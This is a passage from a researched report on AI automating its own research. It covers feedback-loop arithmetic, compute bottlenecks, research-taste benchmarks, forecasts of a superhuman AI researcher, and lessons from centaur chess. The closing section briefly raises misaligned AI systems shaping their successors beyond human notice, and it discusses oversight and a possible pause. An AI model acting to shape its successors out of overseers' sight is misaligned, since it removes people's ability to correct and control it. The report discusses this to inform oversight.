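A loop this weak can still speed up progress considerably if the company keeps adding people and chips. In a simple version of the model where the inputs grow steadily and the three factors stay the same, a loop of 0.59 eventually makes algorithms improve 1/(1 − 0.59), or about 2.4, times as fast as they would without AI. So METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before doesn't show that the loop has passed 1. The calibration also predates that finding, since METR posted a summary of the work in July and Cunningham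 and colleagues published their paper in September.

All three inputs are uncertain, and the 9% is close to a guess. It is based on a March 2026 estimate by Anthropic staff that AI made them four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues assumed that AI gave no benefit when Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, and compared that model with Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, compounded. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. If the true gain was twofold, each point added 4.4% and the loop's strength was about 0.29.

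However, 9% is an average over more than a year, and the effect was probably growing. Cunningham and colleagues note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than that from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Anthropic staff's own estimates tripled between March and October. Taken at face value, that implies an effect of more than 15% per point, unless the models gained about eight points or more over those months. But the staff polls are very weak evidence, and total research effort rises by less than staff productivity does, because research also needs chips.

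The return to research matters just as much. Estimates of how fast algorithms improve vary widely, partly because some cover only pretraining and others cover the whole process of making a model. If research effort triples each year and the other two factors stay the same, the estimates that Cunningham and colleagues list give very different answers:

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Strength of the loop |
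|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times (pretraining, large models) | 0.83 | 0.49 |
| 3 times (pretraining) | 1.00 | 0.59 |
| 3.5 times (whole process) | 1.14 | 0.67 |
| 10 times (whole process) | 2.10 | 1.23 |

At the highest estimate, the loop would already be strong enough. But research effort may be growing faster than the calculation assumes, which would lower the return. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Nobody outside the companies knows how much they spend on coding agents.

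The remaining factor, 6.5, is the best measured, though it depends on the assumption that better algorithms have the same effect as more computing power. The 0.59 is therefore useful mainly for showing what companies would need to measure. It is weak evidence that the loop was below 1 in mid-2026, and it doesn't show how far below.

### Growth spurts

Even if the loop's strength is above 1, it might not stay there. AI is better at improving some algorithms than others, and Cunningham and colleagues show how this could produce a "growth spurt" that ends when the algorithms AI is worse at improving become the bottleneck.

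Suppose training a model involves two processes whose computing costs add up. Let A₁ and A₂ be their efficiencies, so that the costs are 1/A₁ and 1/A₂. The overall efficiency A is then given by

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂.

If both start at 2, each process uses half a unit of compute and the overall efficiency, A, is 1. If AI then makes the second process ten times as efficient but can't help with the first, the compute used by the second falls from 0.5 to 0.05, the total falls to 0.55, and A rises only from 1 to 1.8. Another tenfold gain would bring A to 1.98, and it can never reach 2, however efficient the second process becomes. This is Amdahl's law again, applied to compute instead of working hours.

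The loop weakens as A₂ grows. At the start, a 1% gain in A₂ raises A by 0.5%, but after the tenfold gain, another 1% raises A by only 0.09%. A loop that depended on this link would lose more than four-fifths of its strength, so progress could accelerate sharply for a while and then slow down, even though the AI was still getting better at improving the second process.

Speeding up one component can have little effect on the whole. AlphaEvolve made a kernel used in training Gemini 23% faster, but Gemini's training time fell by only 1%, which suggests that the kernel accounted for about a twentieth of that time. If so, even an instantaneous kernel would save only about 5%. Some components also have limited room for improvement. Code that already runs at half of a chip's theoretical maximum speed can become at most twice as fast.

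Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking an improvement takes few resources, as in making finished models run faster, and least where it takes many, as in designing architectures. This fits the ZGCM team's ratings, in which its agents had the least autonomy in architecture design. If architecture design becomes the bottleneck, progress could slow until AI learns to do it well and then speed up again, so progress might come in spurts with slower periods in between. The acceleration at Anthropic could be one of these spurts. A year or so of data isn't enough to tell a spurt from a lasting change, but knowing which kinds of algorithms had improved would help.

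### Narrow and broad acceleration

AI could also become much better at AI research without improving as quickly at anything else. The feedback loop needs only the abilities that help find better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues call these "narrow capabilities" and use "broad capabilities" for the abilities that matter to the rest of the economy.

If the loop for narrow capabilities is stronger than 1, algorithms will improve faster and faster. Broad capabilities will also accelerate if better algorithms keep helping them as much as before. Better algorithms might help less, though, for example because skill at running a hospital ward depends on data that nobody has collected. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term, because computers already beat people at many well-defined optimisation problems. Progress would then probably accelerate in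 maths, software and other work where a program can check the answers, and lag in messier work.

Many businesses had seen little effect from AI by 2026. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten said AI had made no difference to their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. Firms may have been slow to adopt AI, so the survey is only weak evidence about what the models could do.

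The two kinds of capability may be hard to separate. A system built only to optimise training could discover an algorithm that learns from far fewer examples, or one that lets a model keep learning while people use it. Either could quickly help with work that has no automatic score. But if AI research itself depends on broad abilities such as taste, people would still limit the pace of a narrow acceleration. Agents would make current methods much more efficient, but people would still have to come up with new ones.

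### Waiting for experiments

Computing power may limit the pace more than people do. Researchers have to test their ideas on chips, and if a company doesn't have enough chips to run its experiments, removing every human delay would hardly speed up its research.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily research labour can replace computing power. Both also worked on the paper by Cunningham and colleagues. They used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over that period, so if the two are good substitutes, the companies should have started using far more computing per employee.

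By that measure they are substitutes, with an elasticity of about 2.6. But frontier models grew enormously over the period, which made experiments on nearly full-sized models more expensive. When Whitfill and Wu instead counted how many such experiments a company could afford, the estimate fell to −0.1. Their economic model doesn't allow negative values, but the result is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that labour and experiments have to grow together, so a million artificial researchers would add nothing without more experiments.

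The data can't settle which estimate is right, because they include only 27 observations, one for each company in each year, and Whitfill and Wu had to estimate many of the inputs. They assumed every company always used a third as much computing for research as for training. Epoch AI has since estimated that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. The error would matter less if the true ratio had stayed constant, but Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the lower estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio changed. The higher estimate is fragile too. It dropped from 2.6 to 0.9, just low enough to imply complements, when they calculated the price of computing differently.

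One of the two main replies to the argument that computing will be the bottleneck is that AI could run smaller experiments. The computing power needed for one full-size experiment could run 1,000 experiments at a thousandth of the size, and these are nearly as useful if the results hold for large models. But human researchers already do this, so AI would have to be better than they are at predicting the results of large experiments from small ones. The ZGCM team's small tests of different architectures didn't settle which one to use, which suggests that such predictions are hard.

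The other reply is that better researchers waste fewer experiments. This is plausible, because a researcher who can predict which ideas will fail doesn't need to test them. Predicting this takes research taste, so the human bottleneck and the computing bottleneck are partly the same problem. An agent with poor taste wastes computing on experiments that a better researcher would skip, as METR's agents seem to have done in the NanoGPT contest.

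A shortage of chips for training could also limit progress. Cunningham and colleagues cite research finding that many past improvements in algorithms helped large models much more than small ones. In an extreme case, once a company was training at the largest scale it could afford, even a perfect algorithm would add nothing until it bought more chips. However, researchers may have found these algorithms because companies kept building larger models. If the supply of chips stopped growing, researchers would have a stronger reason to look for methods that work well in small training runs, as many university laboratories already do.

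AI companies can also use the revenue from better models to buy more chips. That relieves the shortage more slowly than new software would, because somebody has to build the chips, data centres and power supply.

A direct test would be to give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing and compare what they achieve. Cunningham and colleagues note that this would be expensive, and suggest reducing the cost by using AI labour instead of people. A company could also ask its managers how much more progress they would make with twice as many researchers, with twice as much computing, and with both, which would be cheaper still.

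## How long would an AI go on needing human researchers?

AI will need human researchers as long as humans are better at some essential part of the work, and research taste may be the last such part. Some people think models will acquire taste just as they acquired other skills. Others think AI can manage without much of it, because most progress comes from small improvements. Still others think taste requires slow experience or a new idea about how to build AI, in which case humans would be needed longest.

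### Having ideas and carrying them out

Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Seven worked at frontier AI companies, four had left one, nine were academics, and the rest worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits. Seventeen described much the same path, in which AI masters coding and then gradually takes over AI research. People would direct the work for a while, but one professor predicted that they would become the bottleneck and companies would then try to remove them.

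Fifteen of the researchers distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and they often expected ideas to be the harder part for AI. Many thought models lacked creativity. Two thought the real difficulty was validation, since an AI can easily produce many ideas but then has to tell which ones are good.

A PhD student explained that this might be so hard because most research ideas are mediocre and a few are extremely valuable, while models tend to learn what is typical. Suppose 99 of 100 ideas would each improve a model by 0.1% and the other would improve it by 10%. A judge that calls every idea minor is right 99% of the time but misses the idea that accounts for half the gain. The student added that experts with decades of experience struggle with this too, so an AI could match them without being very good at it.

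Researchers at frontier companies mostly saw a clear path to automating their work, while academics more often expected major obstacles. The company researchers had seen more of the latest systems, but some participants pointed out that the companies have a financial reason to exaggerate. Field and colleagues invited 182 people and interviewed 25, some of whom they found through recommendations, so the interviews are a poor guide to how common each opinion is. They also took place before most of the evidence about whether models can learn taste was available.

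### Can models learn taste?

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) provides the best evidence that they can. It gave models eight research problems, in areas such as choosing training data and making a model resist hostile prompts. The model being tested was not allowed to write the experiments' code. It described an experiment, a separate coding agent carried it out on a single H100 chip, and the model used the results to plan the next one. Each attempt at a problem could use up to 40 hours of computing.

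At least two human experts tried each problem under the same conditions, and the model was compared with the best human attempt. If the expert needed 20 hours of computing to reach a score that the model reached in 10, the model's multiplier was 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the experts' cost. The best models' multiplier had doubled about every three months since December 2025, a rate that would produce a 16-fold rise in a year.

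However, the quality of the models' final results rose much more slowly. Measured against the expert's result, it doubled about every 14.6 months (a 1.8-fold rise per year) and showed no sign of speeding up. Models were quickly getting better at reaching an expert's result with less computing, but only gradually better at going beyond it. Using less computing is very valuable to a company short of chips, but going beyond the expert's result may matter more for finding things people would have missed.

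These results look much better for AI than those from TASTE, where models scored near chance at comparing research proposals. This is probably because the models in TasteVal saw the result of each experiment before choosing the next, so they could recover from a bad guess. Jaffe and Sherburn also asked models to predict the results of 1,173 experiments. The best models' predictions had about half the avoidable error of a naive guess that the next score would equal the last. At the current rate of improvement, models would eliminate 90% of that error by about October 2030. People may not meet that standard themselves, but the projection suggests that models are improving much more slowly at judging ideas in advance than at learning from experiments.

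Models were also worse than the experts at telling real improvements from random variation. The strongest experts first measured how much scores varied between identical runs, then ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result.

TasteVal doesn't test the choice of problem, and it normally gives models a scoring program. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the program on four problems, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. Four problems are too few to be sure the drop was real, and the comparison is unfair to the models because the experts had kept their scoring. But if losing the score only halves the multiplier, one doubling would make up for the loss, and on the recent trend a doubling takes three months. Both models lost a similar proportion, so there was no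 sign that progress is slower on problems without a score.

More thinking may also have helped. A version of Opus 5.0 that had to keep reasoning while experiments ran was about 1.4 times as efficient with computing, though the estimate was too uncertain to rule out no gain. It often wrote down predictions before an experiment and set conditions for abandoning it, habits that the agents in the shadow evaluations badly needed.

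### Can AI manage without it?

If most AI progress is routine, as Anthropic argues, an AI may need less research taste than people think. Big ideas such as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, come years apart.

TasteVal gives this some support. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 of the AI submissions by how original they were. Most of the better ones combined existing methods, and none contained a component new to the research literature. But none of the experts' submissions did either, and 72% of them also combined existing methods. So on these problems, a model could match good researchers without inventing anything. Forty hours on one chip is probably too little for most inventions, though, so the experiment can't show how much AI research as a whole depends on them.

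Big ideas might also become a bottleneck sooner if AI speeds up everything else. Suppose AI research needs a new big idea after every five years of routine progress at the old pace. If AI makes the routine work ten times as fast, the field will need one every six months. Progress would then slow down unless people produced big ideas ten times as often. The extra experiments might turn up some of these ideas by accident, but nobody knows how often.

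This argument is therefore a good reason to expect AI to achieve a lot before it has good research taste, but a weaker reason to expect it to stop needing human researchers.

### Slow lessons

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that researchers can take a long time to learn whether a change to an algorithm improved a model. Chan and colleagues report that frontier training runs can last three months or more. A company that judged ideas only by its largest runs would get a handful of clear results a year, whereas a model learning to code can get thousands of scored attempts in a day. Some ideas take even longer to evaluate, and the PhD student told Field and colleagues that nobody can recognise many of the most important ones beforehand.

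But human researchers learn under the same conditions. Someone with 20 years of experience has seen only a few big ideas succeed, but has still learned something about which ideas are promising. An AI could also learn from the company's records and, more quickly, from small experiments. It would still have to learn a lot from relatively few examples, which people have generally done better than language models.

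An AI may therefore still develop research taste despite slow feedback, but later. The delay would probably be longer if current methods can't produce good judgement. Anthropic accepts that more computing and data might not be enough to turn a competent researcher into a great one. Progress might then require a new idea, such as a replacement for the transformer. Anthropic considers this unlikely because every ability it can measure has kept improving, but the abilities in doubt are the hardest to measure.

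The strongest evidence is that models can learn to design experiments and improve them as results come in. There is much less evidence that they can learn to choose problems or judge the promise of an unusual idea before anyone has tried it. Forecasts of how long AI will need human researchers depend mainly on how quickly models learn those skills.

### Forecasts

Forecasters often treat coding and research as separate milestones. AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* defines a "superhuman coder" as a system that carries out experiments far faster than a company's best programmer, but doesn't have to choose which ones to run. The AI Futures Project, the group behind that forecast, uses "Superhuman AI Researcher" for a later stage, when a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers with no AI.

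In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all predicted that this researcher would probably arrive in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slowed AI development much. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. They reached their dates for the AI researcher in several ways:

| Method | Date for the AI researcher | What has to hold |
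|---|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in research taste | July or September 2027 | Taste keeps improving as fast as it has lately |
| Extend staff's own estimates of AI's help | Mid-2028 | The estimates are accurate and keep growing at the same rate |
| Extend the automation of tasks at Anthropic | Late 2027 | The remaining tasks are no harder to automate |
| Extend AI's growing effect on research per point of model ability | July or December 2027 | Each extra point keeps adding more than the last |
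| Keep only the simulations that match METR's estimate for Anthropic | February 2027 | METR is right about how much AI has sped up research |

How long an AI would need human researchers depends heavily on the last tasks to be automated. Anthropic reported that the share of its research and development that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August, as Chan and colleagues note. The share may not reach 100% as soon as that trend implies, because companies naturally automate the easiest work first. The last few per cent could take longer than all the rest, and those tasks probably need the most taste. On the other hand, most simple extrapolations leave out any further speed-up from AI, so their dates could be too late.

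The methods share much of their evidence, so their agreement is weaker support than it seems. METR's very uncertain estimate for Anthropic influenced the forecasters more than anything else. The forecasts have also changed very quickly. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead said in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that their dates had barely moved and that they felt somewhat more confident. At that time, their most aggressive model gave less than a 4% chance of the acceleration they now think AI is causing. Lifland's median date for the AI researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027.

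Zvi Mowshowitz, who follows AI closely and also sees taste as the main limit, puts the chance of such a researcher in 2027 at slightly under 50%. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he would be surprised if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028, unless people slow progress down. Naam found short task lengths in real company work, which is a reason to doubt forecasts based on benchmarks, but the November update relies mostly on METR's estimate of how fast a company is progressing.

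TasteVal shows how sensitive such forecasts are to assumptions about taste. When Jaffe and Sherburn put its faster trend into the AI Futures Project's model and changed nothing else, the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028, and the chance that improving taste alone could sustain an intelligence explosion rose from 51% to 88%. They call this a naive extrapolation because it assumes that taste improves as fast on frontier research as on their small problems.

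In an older study, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked forecasters what difference it would make if AI could do long research projects. In 2025, they surveyed eight AI forecasting experts and ten "superforecasters", people with excellent records at predicting world events. According to METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), the forecasters estimated the probability that some two-year period before 2029 would bring as much growth in "effective compute" as the six years from 2018 to 2024. Effective compute combines the computing power used to train models with the efficiency of their algorithms. The median estimate was 20% among the experts and 8% among the superforecasters.

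The researchers then asked people to suppose that AI had beaten human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month. The superforecasters raised their estimate to 18%, while the experts' estimate rose less, to 20.5%. Supposing that AI did well on day-long tasks made little difference, partly because many participants already expected that by 2027. One participant said the shorter tests seemed to miss novelty and open-ended planning. An AI that did well for a month without a fixed goal would have many of the skills for which AI research still needs people, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that AI research could then become fully automated much sooner.

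Even so, 18% is low. One reason may be that automating research doesn't build chips, and both groups thought computing power was unlikely to grow much faster. Suppose computing power grows fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, so effective compute grows 15-fold. Tripling that pace would mean growth of 15³, or 3,375-fold, in a year. If computing power still grew fivefold, algorithmic efficiency would have to grow 675-fold, about six years of improvement at the old rate. An AI could therefore replace researchers and still not triple the pace by this measure.

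The study had only 18 participants, and it is out of date. If the time horizons that Kinniment and colleagues measured in November 2026 keep doubling at the same rate, they will reach a month of full-time work, or about 160 hours, around August 2027. But an AI reaches that time horizon by completing half of a set of tasks with checkable answers, which is much easier than beating researchers at open-ended projects. Chan and colleagues tentatively extrapolate that AI research projects lasting months will be automated by mid-2028.

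None of these forecasts is directly about when people will stop being useful. The AI Futures Project's definition compares AI researchers with human researchers, but a company could prefer AI alone to people alone and still get the best results from a team of both. This happened in chess, where computers played better than people, but teams of both played better still.

### What happened in chess

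IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Yet eight years later, in a "freestyle" tournament that allowed any combination of people and computers, teams beat powerful chess machines playing alone. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* reports that the winning team, ZackS, had no grandmasters or other titled players, but finished ahead of the huge Hydra machines and beat a grandmaster's team in the final. Kasparov concluded that a good way of working with a machine mattered more than the person's strength at chess.

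The tournaments ran from 2005 to 2008, according to *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh and Loewenstein, 2024). It is less clear when teams lost their advantage. *AI in Chess* (2026) puts this at roughly 2014, about 17 years after Deep Blue's victory. By early 2024, engines had been too strong for the strategy to make sense "for years now", according to Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024).

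According to the same post, people usually contributed by choosing between programs that recommended different moves, and rarely added their own judgement of the position. That choice stopped mattering as the engines improved. It became useful again when new engines worked on quite different principles, but by then a program made the choice, which left people with little to offer. *AI in Chess* puts the rating gap between the best engine and people at about 820 points. The standard rating formula implies that a player that far behind would score less than one point in 100 games.

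So being better than people wasn't enough to make the chess machines independent of them. A Superhuman AI Researcher might likewise benefit from human colleagues for some time, until it no longer made mistakes they could catch. The chess example also shows that people can't count on keeping the job of choosing between machines' suggestions, even though it may look secure.

But AI research differs from chess in ways that could keep humans and AIs working together for longer. A freestyle chess game took a few hours at most and ended with an undisputed result, and engines could learn from enormous numbers of games against themselves. A research direction may take a year to pay off, and people may disagree about whether it did. People also have to decide what a good AI would be like, since no rules define that the way the rules of chess define winning.

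People can also work more closely with a language model than with a chess engine. Shoresh and Loewenstein point out that human teammates talk to find out who is better at what, and that they can't do this with a neural network that can't explain itself. A language model can at least give reasons for its idea and answer objections, even if its explanation is sometimes wrong.

The period could be shorter in AI research than the 17 years it lasted in chess, so chess is no basis for predicting 17 years. Companies spend vastly more on automating AI research than anyone ever spent on chess, and a better AI researcher can help build the next one, which a better chess engine can't do.

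### A short or a long handover

If people and AI work together for many years, the remaining human work will probably limit how fast AI improves. The transition will be slower, and people will have more chances to find out whether they can trust AI's judgement. If each training run takes three months, six months of joint work would cover about two successive models, and five years would cover about 20.

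The number of decisions matters because good research judgment is hard to tell from luck. Suppose a company makes ten major research decisions a year with clear results, and each time compares its AI's choice with its researchers' choice. An AI only as good as the researchers would have a 17% chance of winning at least seven of the ten comparisons. Over four years and 40 decisions, its chance of winning at least 70% would fall below 1%. A company that handed over control after one year would therefore be relying on much weaker evidence than one that waited four.

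Chan and colleagues warn that a short handover would also give society less time to adapt, and that misaligned systems might shape their successors if people could no longer notice. Lifland and colleagues think companies are not on track to align a Superhuman AI Researcher, so they call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement.

If competition allows it, companies could also keep people to check AI's work after AI can do research without them. Anthropic expects most human effort to move to oversight and verification if AI begins to build its own successors. A similar shift may have started at OpenAI, where recorded work on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September 2026, the largest absolute increase in any major research area.

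A long handover also gives people more time to lose the skills they need to check AI's work. But companies could start collecting evidence about AI's judgement before a handover begins, by recording what their AI would have chosen each time researchers made an important decision.
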